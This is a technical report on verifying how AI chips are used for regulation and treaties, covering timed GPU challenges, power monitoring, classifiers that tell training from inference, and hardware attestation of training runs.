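In a hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target value. It can do no better than try one input after another, so a lower target takes more work on average. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function that needs a lot of memory, so the puzzle occupies both the chip's general-purpose cores and its memory.

On the T4, answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model, and a model that used 9 GB of memory caused more delay than one that used 2 GB. But solving times vary widely because the search depends on luck, so the verifier needs many samples to detect a change.

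#### Sequential calculations

A verifiable delay function is a calculation whose steps must be done in order. In this study, the GPU repeatedly squared a very large number, and each squaring needed the previous result. Extra cores cannot speed up a single calculation, so the researchers ran many at once to occupy more of the chip.

Solving times were much more consistent than those for hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The probe is sensitive to work on the general-purpose cores, so how well it detects a language model depends on how the model's software uses the chip.

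#### Matrix multiplication

AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, which the first two probes barely use. The third probe therefore has the GPU multiply large matrices. In the H100 tests, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 7 × 10^13 operations. Language models that used the tensor cores more heavily slowed the answers more.

The verifier can check the multiplication without repeating it. If the GPU reports that A × B = C, the verifier can choose a random list of numbers x and check that A × (B × x) equals C × x. Monfared and colleagues ran this check five times, which takes about 3 × 10^10 operations, around 2,000 times fewer than the original multiplication. With lists of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks.

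#### Memory residency

The fourth probe tests whether certain data are still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier first has the GPU store a large block of random data. At an unpredictable later time, it sends a nonce and asks for a hash that requires reading the block in an unpredictable order. If the data have moved to the server's main memory, they must travel over the slower PCIe connection, so the answer arrives late.

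The researchers stored 60 GB on an H100 and ran 550 tests. Response times in the two situations differed by more than 350 milliseconds, so they were easy to tell apart. When the chip also ran a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the stored data no longer fit in memory and the delay became visible.

#### Overheads and reliability

Monfared and colleagues compared the probes' overhead while the GPU ran language models for ten minutes. The three computing probes noticeably slowed text generation. Because they ran continuously, they also increased power use and took up memory. The memory test ran at random times within two-minute periods and had a negligible effect on power and speed.

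The memory test uses little electricity, but it ties up much of the chip's memory. An H100 typically has 80 GB, so a 60 GB block leaves only 20 GB for the owner's work. A small model may still run at full speed in that space, but a large one has to be spread over more chips.

The four probes can only indicate that something else was using the same resources; they do not count the operations the chip performs for its owner. A slow answer could come from training, permitted inference or a network delay. The researchers describe the probes as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. They did not set formal time limits or measure how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss real activity, so a regulator could not yet use a late answer as evidence of a violation.

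It is also hard to tell which chip did the work. The researchers tried to use tiny rounding differences characteristic of each GPU model, which can distinguish an H100 from a T4 but not one H100 from another. A correct, on-time answer therefore shows that some suitable chip was available, but it may not be the one the verifier meant to test. This is a serious gap if the prover could own chips missing from the inventory.

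### Filling a chip's memory

A more ambitious proposal is to fill the chip's memory so that it has no room for other work. The verifier would send each chip enough random data to occupy 99% of its memory at the start of an inspection period, then ask for the data back at the end. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip with no other storage could return it only by keeping nearly all its memory occupied throughout.

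Sending that much data is impractical for a large cluster. Filling one chip's 80 GB memory takes over 13 minutes at 100 MB per second, and 20,000 chips would need about 1.6 million GB. The verifier could instead send a short random number from which the chip generates the data by a deliberately slow calculation. It would then send frequent queries that the chip can answer quickly only if it still has the data. This reduces the traffic and lets the verifier check throughout the period rather than only at the end.

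Real servers also have disks, main memory and ordinary processors. The questions must therefore be hard enough that a chip cannot answer in time using data stored elsewhere, and an ordinary processor cannot do the calculation instead. The large gap that Monfared and colleagues measured suggests that timing can detect when data has been moved to main memory, but they did not try to fill a chip completely or test a whole cluster.

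The amount of memory left free also matters more in a cluster than on a single chip. Twenty gigabytes is too little to train a frontier model, but 20,000 chips with 20 GB free on each have 400,000 GB in total. Developers routinely divide large models among many chips, so leaving a quarter of the memory free would make large-scale training less efficient without ruling it out. Filling 99% of the memory would be much more restrictive.

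The main limitation of memory filling is that a chip whose memory is full cannot do permitted work either. Researchers have sketched ways to let it run only one approved calculation, but these rely on cryptography that would slow the work enormously. If the aim is only to keep chips idle, switching them off and checking that they stay cool is simpler. Memory filling might still be useful for short, unannounced tests of chips that the prover says are idle but wants to keep switched on.

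### Proofs of useful work

Timed puzzles waste electricity because nobody needs the answers. Proof of useful work is meant to avoid this by having a chip prove that it did calculations its owner wanted anyway. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) proposes such a scheme for matrix multiplication, which it estimates typically makes up at least half of the computing load in AI training, and often 70–80%. A proof could therefore cover much, but not all, of a training run.

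A blockchain called Pearl already uses a version of this method, described in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026). The chip commits to two matrices with a hash. It then adds noise derived from that commitment, multiplies the altered matrices and hashes the intermediate results. Each hash has a small, known chance of falling below a target and earning a reward, so the number of successes indicates roughly how many multiplications took place.

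The proof shows that someone multiplied matrices, but not that the work was useful. Pearl's check accepts random matrices by design, because participants may choose their own inputs. Basu built a program that multiplied random numbers, and a group of Pearl users accepted 44 of its results. The most common Pearl software also appeared to contain no code for running AI models. A verifier therefore could not tell from such proofs whether the calculations belonged to the declared model.

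These proofs give a lower bound on the work done. If a developer declares 10^26 operations and proves them all, it has performed at least that many. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* makes the same point about proof of useful work in general. Such a proof limits other activity only if the proven work nearly fills the chips' capacity. In the running example, 10^26 operations are 40% of the theoretical peak, so the proofs do not rule out a further 1.5 × 10^26. Much of that capacity is probably lost while chips wait for data, but the proofs cannot show how much.

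### When an outside measurement is useful

Power readings are most informative about whether chips were running at all. In the A100 tests, an idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a busy one can draw several hundred. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a working H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt before cooling. If a developer said that 2,000 of its 20,000 chips had been switched off for 146 days when they had actually been working, the undisclosed work would have used about 7 gigawatt-hours. Meters on the servers would clearly show this, and the discrepancy would be too large to attribute to uncertainty about the energy per operation.

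Electricity use can also help find chips that are missing from the inventory. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, the same as 20 average American households. Such a load is fairly conspicuous if it has its own grid connection. It is much harder to identify inside a large factory, which inspectors would have to visit. The method also does not cover sites that generate their own power.

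If chips are known to be busy, a verifier can use an outside energy reading to detect a large error in the on-chip count, but not a moderate one. The verifier divides the energy used by the number of operations reported and checks whether the result is plausible. Suppose 16-bit work on an A100 actually uses 1.5 pJ per operation. If a faulty meter counts only half the operations, the apparent figure will be 3.0 pJ, well above the measured maximum of 2.19 pJ. If it misses a quarter of them, the apparent figure will be 2.0 pJ, which is below the maximum, so the verifier won't detect the error. In a true total of 10^26 operations, that undercount would hide 2.5 × 10^25.

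This comparison requires the verifier to know the number format. Otherwise, the plausible range extends to 19.5 pJ, and a meter that missed nine in ten operations could still give a believable result. The ranges also come from chips that were busy throughout each measurement, so a verifier would need wider ranges for chips that often wait for data.

A domestic regulator that already has attested counts could therefore use power meters as an inexpensive check for gross errors, such as a factory defect that affects every chip the same way. It should not use them to decide whether a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 operations has crossed a threshold of 10^26.

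Rival states would probably rely more on outside measurements, but they would also need to detect discrepancies that are a smaller share of the total, because a tenth of a large cluster can train a model that an agreement forbids. Power readings alone cannot detect discrepancies that small, and timed challenges have no established error rates. These states would need to take power readings, rerun the declared work, and perhaps record network traffic as well. They would still need a trustworthy way to observe the clock speed.

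## Telling training from inference and other work

The hypothetical developer's account included 16 million chip-hours of inference for customers. At 40% utilisation, those hours amount to about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold for a whole model. Attested meters could confirm that the chips did this much work, but not that the work was inference.

Some rules would depend heavily on whether a workload is labeled training or inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, cites a proposed international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds but allow inference. Workload classification is meant to check the label from outward signals, without access to the developer's code or data.

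### Outward signs of training

Training repeats the same step many times: a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

The three phases of each training step draw different amounts of power, so a training run produces a repeating power pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update stands out most. Power briefly drops during this phase, probably because the chip spends more of it moving data through memory than calculating.

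Total energy is a weaker guide than this pattern. Training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same token because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. But a chip's power readings don't include the number of tokens, so a chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens could use as much energy as one that is training.

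A model also needs more memory to train than to run, because during training the chip has to store activations as well as the weights and the planned adjustments to them. However, a large model in inference can fill as much memory as a small one in training, so it helps to look at how memory use changes over time, for example how soon it levels off after the work starts.

Chips that train a model together exchange data at each step. Inference on a large model can also involve several chips, but the traffic follows a different pattern. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was harder to disguise than training on one, and they attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink. They measured traffic over PCIe but not NVLink, so their classifier could have detected NVLink traffic only indirectly, such as through its effect on power.

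The share of matrix arithmetic is much less useful for telling training from inference, because a high share is typical of both. Monfared and colleagues cite studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. A high share can help distinguish AI from cryptocurrency mining.

A related measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 deliberately difficult non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training. Reading a prompt can look especially similar to training because the model processes many tokens at once. Writing an answer one token at a time is easier to distinguish from training because the chip spends more time waiting for memory.

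### How researchers train and judge a classifier

Since no single signal is enough, researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of signals indicate training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run workloads of known types and record the signals.
2. They divide each recording into short windows, such as 30 seconds, and summarise each window as a list of numbers called features. Examples are the average power, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats.
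3. An algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the types. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees into a probability that the window shows training.
4. The researchers test the classifier on recordings it has not processed before. All windows from one run must stay together, because otherwise the classifier could score well by matching a window to others from the same run.

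Several measures describe the result:

- Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly.
- Recall is the share of training windows that it labels as training.
- The false-positive rate is the share of other windows that it wrongly labels as training.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Accuracy can mislead when training is rare. If only 1% of windows contain training, a classifier that labels every window "not training" will be 99% accurate but detect no training.

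### Results from built-in readings

Rahman and Tajdari used Nvidia's standard monitoring software to record nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving over PCIe. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the work.

The researchers made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The researchers computed 166 features from each window.

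Over the whole collection, the classifier reached 98.2% accuracy with 30-second windows, with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need training examples from a variety of hardware.

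#### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate unfamiliar disguises, they left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it.

| Disguised training | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Families included in the classifier's training data | 100% |
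| 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, each absent from its training data | 95.2% on average; 59.1% for the hardest |
| Two families designed with that access, each absent from its training data | 42.6% and 87.4% |
| All 20 families, each absent from the training data | 92.2% on average |

The four families that used several GPUs are among the 18 in the second row, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each. All the workloads in the table are training, so the percentages measure recall, not false alarms.

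The classifier was most vulnerable to disguises it had not been trained on. A version trained only on ordinary workloads missed some families of disguise almost entirely. Retraining solved the problem, but a regulator needs examples of a disguise before it can retrain, and the first example might come from a violation it discovers by other means.

The drop to 43% is also a problem for agreements between rival states. A state would want to inspect any monitoring software installed in its data centres, but knowing how the software works makes it easier to evade. Rahman and Tajdari consider it a disaster scenario for governance if a developer obtains the classifier, but this might be normal under a treaty.

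### What the results assume

The experiments used single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs spread across many machines that communicate over other kinds of networks. Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

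The 3.06% false-positive rate may also differ in a real data centre. The test workloads did not include inference services with many simultaneous users, which are among the most important workloads to distinguish from training. The disguises used standard AI software, and a developer that wrote its own low-level code might produce signals the classifier has never processed. The tests used only Nvidia chips.

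The most important assumption is that nobody can falsify the readings. It is fairly reasonable for a cloud company monitoring its customers, including those who split a run between providers, because the customers do not control the machine's underlying software. It is not reasonable for a developer that owns its chips and could return invented readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such a developer would require three hardware protections:

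- a tamper-resistant path for the readings, like the one an operation counter needs
- a signature on the readings, with a nonce to prevent replay
- a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

If the chip or a secure processor beside it ran the classifier, the verifier could receive only a signed label instead of all nine readings.

### Power readings from outside the chip

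Gargiulo and Kulp used their own power probe to make 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on a single H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

The probe took 10 million readings a second, but a lower rate may be enough. Most of the useful AI signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the results.

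The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the kinds, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule based on the power drop during the optimizer update raised detection of the hardest kind to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%.

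These results come from one chip with its own probe. A meter covering a whole server or rack would combine the signals of several chips, which might make the brief drops harder to find.

But even a crude outside meter can add information. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the plug's readings were 68–80 watts higher. For some disguises, the difference rose to 180–230 watts because the main processor was doing extra work that the GPU's readings did not include.

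### Why most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common training is. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs using one 30-second window for each, and 100 of the jobs are training. Using the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the expected results are:

| | Training | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 303 |

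Only 99 of the 402 alarms are correct, so about three in four are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were training, about 97% of the alarms would be false. In the original experiments, more than 97% of alarms were correct because training made up over 60% of the runs.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse if every alarm leads to an investigation. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so at this rate a chip that never trains a model would produce about 88 false alarms a day, and 20,000 such chips would produce about 1.8 million.

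#### Repeated readings

One remedy is to require several alarms before anyone investigates. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be:

0.0306 × 0.0306 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.00003

About 97 of the 100 training jobs would still trigger all three alarms, but on average fewer than one of the 9,900 other jobs would.

The errors are probably not independent, because an inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Independent errors should mostly average out over a longer window, but in Rahman and Tajdari's results, extending the window from 15 seconds to two minutes improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the worst case, the same 303 jobs would trigger the alarm every time, and repeating the measurement would not help. Readings from different days or different stages of a job should help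 more than consecutive ones.

Checking many windows of the same job can also expose disguised training. If the classifier flags 43% of a job's windows, the job will stand out from ordinary work, where the classifier flags about 3%. But this works only if the detection rate is similar across versions of a disguise. An average of 43% could also mean that the classifier nearly always detects some versions and almost never detects others.

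#### A different threshold

The verifier can also change the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm. As a hypothetical example, a higher threshold might reduce the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%, which would produce 80 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to prefer a higher threshold, to avoid accusing legitimate customers, and a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a lower one.

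A large training run lasts for weeks on thousands of chips, so the verifier can miss many windows and still detect it. A high threshold therefore suits frontier training, at least when developers have not disguised it. Raising the threshold would probably reduce recall more for disguised training, because its windows are more likely to fall just above the old threshold.

False alarms matter less when the classifier is used to divide a known total of chip-hours between training and other work. The developer's account listed 42 million chip-hours of training and 19 million of inference and weather simulation. At the measured rates, the classifier would miss about 0.5 million chip-hours of training and wrongly count about 0.6 million chip-hours of other work as training. These errors would nearly cancel, so the estimate would be close enough for most compute accounting, provided nobody had disguised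 the work.

### Finer counters and what they reveal

With more detailed readings, a verifier can answer narrower questions. Xu and colleagues (2026) developed Wave, which reads a GPU's performance counters during inference. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses these readings to check whether a model is above a claimed minimum size or below a claimed maximum. The check works because the number of operations in a matrix multiplication and the amount of data it loads depend on the model's dimensions. The claim fails if the code finds a model that would break the claimed limit but still match the readings.

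According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies types of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy, but collecting its counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-second calculation would take 13 to 54 seconds. This is far too slow for continuous monitoring, though a verifier could use Wave for occasional tests. Wave's accuracy is not comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own 98.2%, because Wave does not try to distinguish training from inference.

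Simple readings can also reveal what type of neural network is being trained. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of seven GPU signals, including power, temperature and memory use, from 3,430 AI training jobs to help operators run data centres more efficiently. Their random forest distinguished 26 types of neural network from 60-second samples with up to 93% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for samples from the start of a job, perhaps because loading data looks similar for many models. Heim and colleagues cite a later result of 95% on the same dataset, for ten broader types.

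All the labelled jobs in these early results were training, so the results don't show that a classifier can tell training from inference, although they are sometimes cited as evidence that workload classification works. They are better evidence of a privacy risk. Rahman and Tajdari call their similar readings privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, training data or hyperparameters, but someone who has them may still be able to infer what kind of model the developer is using. This is another reason to run the classifier on the device and disclose only its label.

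### Training that consists partly of inference

The distinction between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training. The model generates many attempts, called rollouts, at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

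Generating a rollout is inference, even though its purpose is training, and it can take up much of the training time. At MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, researchers presented a method called DAS that reduced rollout time by more than 30% without changing the course of training. They noted that the longest rollouts largely determined how long the whole process took.

Suppose a developer spends 10 million chip-hours on reinforcement learning, and half of that time goes to generating rollouts on separate chips. A perfect classifier would label those 5 million hours as inference. At 40% utilisation, they amount to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70% of the European threshold. If the same chips alternated between generating and training, the label could depend on when each measurement window began.

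Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their categories of training, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test it either. The closest evidence comes from a family of disguised workloads that combined training with inference. The first classifier detected between 52% and 60% of these, and a later version detected 87% without having processed that family before. A reinforcement-learning run that nobody is trying to hide might be easier to detect, but this has not been tested.

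A legal definition can avoid some of the ambiguity. If "training" means only computation that changes a model's weights, the total leaves out the chips that generate rollouts, even though their work contributed to the model. If it means all computation that contributes to training, rollouts count, but the verifier has to distinguish them from answers for customers. Power and memory readings from the chips cannot show which of the two the output is used for. The European guidelines take the broader approach to non-public synthetic data, which rollouts closely resemble.

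Communication between chips is a more promising signal. Rollouts have to reach the chips that adjust the weights, and the new weights have to return to the chips that generate the next rollouts. Chips that only serve customers do not need to send their answers to a training cluster or receive new weights as often. A record of data passing between groups of chips could therefore reveal that apparent inference was part of a training run. The record would be less conclusive if the developer stored customers' conversations and later trained on them.

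*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on verifying agreements between rival states, argues that neither a model's total training compute nor the split between training and inference would be enough to guard against covert AI development. Two training runs of the same size can have different purposes, as can two periods of inference. To distinguish them, the verifier needs evidence about the programs that ran and the data they used.

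## Attesting the code and settings of a run inside protected hardware

Power and memory readings can indicate that a cluster is training a model, but not which program, settings or data it is using. Protected hardware could confirm these details without exposing them. The prover runs its work, or a program that checks the work, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware then signs a short statement containing only the facts that both sides agreed to disclose.

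### From start-up to signed certificate

The method uses two hardware features, secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its firmware and operating system carry an approved signature. This software controls what the chip does afterwards, so an approved version could make the chip log its work. Confidential computing keeps code and data secret while the chip uses them. Baker and colleagues consider secure boot essential and confidential computing a useful addition. They also want any tampering with secure boot to leave traces.

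With both features, the process could run as follows:

1. The prover and verifier agree on the system software, the checking program and the facts to disclose.
2. The prover hands over commitments to its training code, configuration file, dataset and starting weights.
3. The machines start up under secure boot, and the hardware records a hash of each layer of software it loads.
4. The main processor and the accelerators each sign a report of these hashes, and the verifier compares both reports with reference values. It needs both because the main processor decides which programs the accelerators run.
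5. If the reports pass, the prover releases the keys that decrypt its files inside the TEE. Software there hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments.
6. The training run takes place, and the system software logs what the check will need.
7. The checking program examines the files and logs. The hardware signs a certificate containing the answer, the verifier's nonce, the commitments and the checking program's fingerprint.

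Nvidia already sells the middle part of this process as protection for its customers' data. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), its verification service checks a GPU's report together with one from an AMD or Intel processor. The customer sends secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only after this check.

The reference values normally come from the maker, which a rival state may not trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce the values together by simulating a compliant start-up inside a protected environment. The verifier could also take over the maker's authority to approve system software.

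A verifier may want to keep its tests secret so that the prover can't prepare for them, but a hidden test might extract the prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit the output to a few bits, such as "pass" or "fail", and have the agreed program stop the tests from reading individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted similar confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

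### Checking a compute limit without revealing the model's size

Suppose a rule limits training to 10^26 FLOP, and a developer's configuration file contains three settings:

- model size: 500 billion parameters
- batch size: 16 million tokens per training step
- number of steps: 2 million

The developer gives the verifier a commitment to this file. Inside the TEE, the checking program opens the file, confirms that it matches the commitment and calculates:

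tokens = 16 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^6 = 3.2 × 10^13

training compute ≈ 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is below 10^26, so the certificate reads "under the limit". It does not reveal the number of parameters, the batch size, the number of steps or the total.

So far, the certificate describes a file. For it to describe the training run, the system software has to confirm that the training program used this file, check the size of the model in memory and count the steps the program completed. If the developer started from a model that had already taken 10^25 FLOP to train, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the limit. The certificate should therefore record that the weights started as random numbers, or the program should add the earlier computation to the total.

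Attested operation counts provide a cross-check. The chips should have performed about 9.6 × 10^25 operations for this run, or up to 1.28 × 10^26 if they recomputed all activations. A count of 2 × 10^26 for the same chip-hours would mean the file did not describe all the work.

Yes-or-no answers protect the settings only if the verifier can't keep asking questions. A verifier that changes the limit each time could use ten questions to narrow the total to 1/1,024 of its possible range. The two sides should agree on the questions in advance, and the checking program should refuse any others.

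### Certificates for every workload

Baker and colleagues propose that every job on a large cluster produce a workload certificate that covers more than its chip-hours. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and which parts of memory, or which data packets, will hold the model weights, training data and user data. The system software checks the declaration and the chips sign the result. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

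Checking the declaration is the hard part. The software cannot assume that the data entering a cluster are all the training data, because a model inside the cluster may generate more. It also cannot assume that the file leaving the cluster is the trained model, because weights can be encoded as something else. Baker and colleagues would look for signs inside the cluster, such as the updates that chips exchange during training, which involve the real weights. Recognising weights and data that a prover has disguised remains an open research problem.

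The system software could run these checks itself, or it could sign a log that the verifier would test later in a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

#### Noticing a missing certificate

A prover could simply withhold the certificate for a forbidden run. A protected count of certificates on each chip would reveal the gap, as would a comparison of certified chip-hours with the cluster's known use. Baker and colleagues describe two further safeguards:

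- **Continuous memory:** A chip that never loses power can keep its certificates in memory. To show that it has not restarted, it returns a password that the verifier gave it at start-up.
- **Licensing:** The chip limits its own functions unless the verifier confirms that it has received the certificates.

Compute accounting shows how much work is unexplained, whereas the count of certificates would not show whether the missing job was large or small. In the running example, a missing certificate for 7 million chip-hours would need an explanation, while one for a ten-minute test probably would not.

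All this depends on the chip running the approved system software the whole time. If a chip spent a month running different software, it would issue no certificates and its count would not rise. Baker and colleagues suggest updating the firmware so that nobody can turn secure boot off, or sending surprise queries that only the approved firmware can answer quickly. A hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware would be more direct, but adding one would probably require replacing existing chips. Without such a counter, the verifier could compare the certificates with power readings, which show fairly reliably whether a chip was busy.

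### What the code's fingerprint leaves open

A matching hash does not show what the code does, so someone has to examine the code, either in person or with an automated checker inside the TEE.

The reviewer usually reads source code, but the chip runs a compiled version of it. The verifier therefore needs a trusted way to compile the reviewed source into the program whose hash appears in the report. Baker and colleagues include a secure compiler among the requirements.

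The amount of software is also a problem, because the training program runs on top of an operating system that can interfere with it. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A system built only for verifying AI work could leave out much of that code. Baker and colleagues note that some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines separate, have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed thought that one of these hypervisors could be suitable even for high-stakes use after extensive auditing.

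Even perfect knowledge of the loaded code may not be enough, because attestation usually happens once. Nvidia describes the exchange as typically "a one-time startup event". A large training run lasts for months, and three things can change what the chips execute in that time:

- Unexpected input can exploit a flaw in an approved program and make it carry out instructions in an order its authors never intended.
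- Common AI software such as PyTorch can write and compile new GPU code while it runs, so that code has no hash at start-up.
- Operators have to restart machines after failures. With about 1,400 failures expected in the running example, a single attestation on the first day would say little about the machines that finished the job.

Fresh attestation after every restart solves the last problem. The other two require evidence from the program while it is running.

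### Tracing a program's path

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. Before the run, the verifier maps which steps can legitimately follow one another. A recorder then logs the steps the program takes, and the verifier looks for any transitions that are not on the map.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to programs that use both an ordinary processor and a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, so logging each one would produce far too much data. Nvidia's GPUs arrange threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction together. WarpGuard makes one log entry per warp, which makes the log up to 32 times smaller.

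WarpGuard also logs every kernel, a small program that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each entry identifies the kernel, the point in the main program that launched it and the number of threads it was given. These details matter because someone could replace one approved kernel with another, and the processor and the GPU would each appear to behave normally while together performing the wrong calculation.

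The researchers tested the system on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. It detected a reproduction of a published attack that start-up checks miss. But across eight image-processing models, logging only the start of each function made inference 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and logging every block of instructions made it 15.5 to 120 times slower. Even a slowdown of 1.9 times would extend a 146-day training run to 277 days.

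Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that inserted the recorder. Some ordinary processors have built-in tracing circuits that keep the slowdown below 5%, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for GPUs. Future GPUs with such circuits could run the method with much less delay.

The prototype also collected the processor's log without checking it, needed a person to review the list of kernel launches, and did not cover GPU code that AI software compiles during a run. More importantly for regulation, WarpGuard relies on the operating system and the GPU's drivers being trustworthy, because its designers wanted to protect a robot from outside attackers. A prover that owns the machine controls both, unless secure boot restricts the machine to approved versions.

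Control-flow attestation may suit the checking program better than the training run. A program that multiplies a few settings and compares the result with a limit takes a fraction of a second, so even a slowdown of 120 times would hardly matter.

### Signing a record of each step

Two runs can follow the same path through the same code and still produce different models if their data differ. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) therefore attests to the data going into and out of each stage of training. It is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data.

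Each organisation might promise to remove personal information before training. An attestation at start-up could show that it had loaded the right software, but not that it ran the cleaning step in every round. In VerifiableFL, each stage produces its own signed record with three parts:

- hashes of its inputs, such as the dataset and current model
- a hash of the code that processed them
- hashes of its outputs, such as the updated model

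An auditor then connects the records by comparing hashes. The output of the cleaning stage should have the same hash as the input of the training stage, and the output of one training round should have the same hash as the input of the next. If someone skips a stage, changes the dataset or alters a model in transit, a record will be missing or the hashes won't match. The auditor needs only the hashes, so the data can stay private.

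The system slowed training by less than 12% in tests with six small models, the largest of which had 124 million parameters. The tests simulated training across four organisations, each with one H100 for the language models. Auditing the records of a simulated project with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds.

The researchers' test machine took 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte but only 0.004 seconds to sign the result. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so hashing them on one such machine would take more than 11 minutes. That should be manageable for a frontier developer, which could divide the work among many machines and record the weights only at intervals.

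These records show that the stated code turned the stated inputs into the stated outputs at least once. The machine may also have done other work, so the verifier still needs to account for all the chip-hours. The records can also show that the organisation ran an agreed filter on a dataset, but not that the dataset was suitable before training began.

### How many chips one environment can protect

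Frontier training uses thousands of accelerators, so confidential computing on a single chip would be of limited use. Nvidia's documents show that confidential computing now supports work across several GPUs. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that current GPU versions did not support this, repeating an outdated claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Encrypted links between GPUs |
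|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs | No |
| B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Yes |

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the single-GPU and multi-GPU options for the H100, H200 and B200. In the Protected PCIe mode of the older H100 and H200, the protected environment covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia says attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but that this mode leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted to improve speed. The verifier therefore needs other assurance that nobody has interfered with those connections.

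Support for encrypted links between several B200s is recent. Version 580 of Nvidia's GPU driver allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine, according to its release notes. A user later reported in a thread on Nvidia's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on version 590.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack. When Nvidia announced it in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that it encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia now says the platform's chips are in full production.

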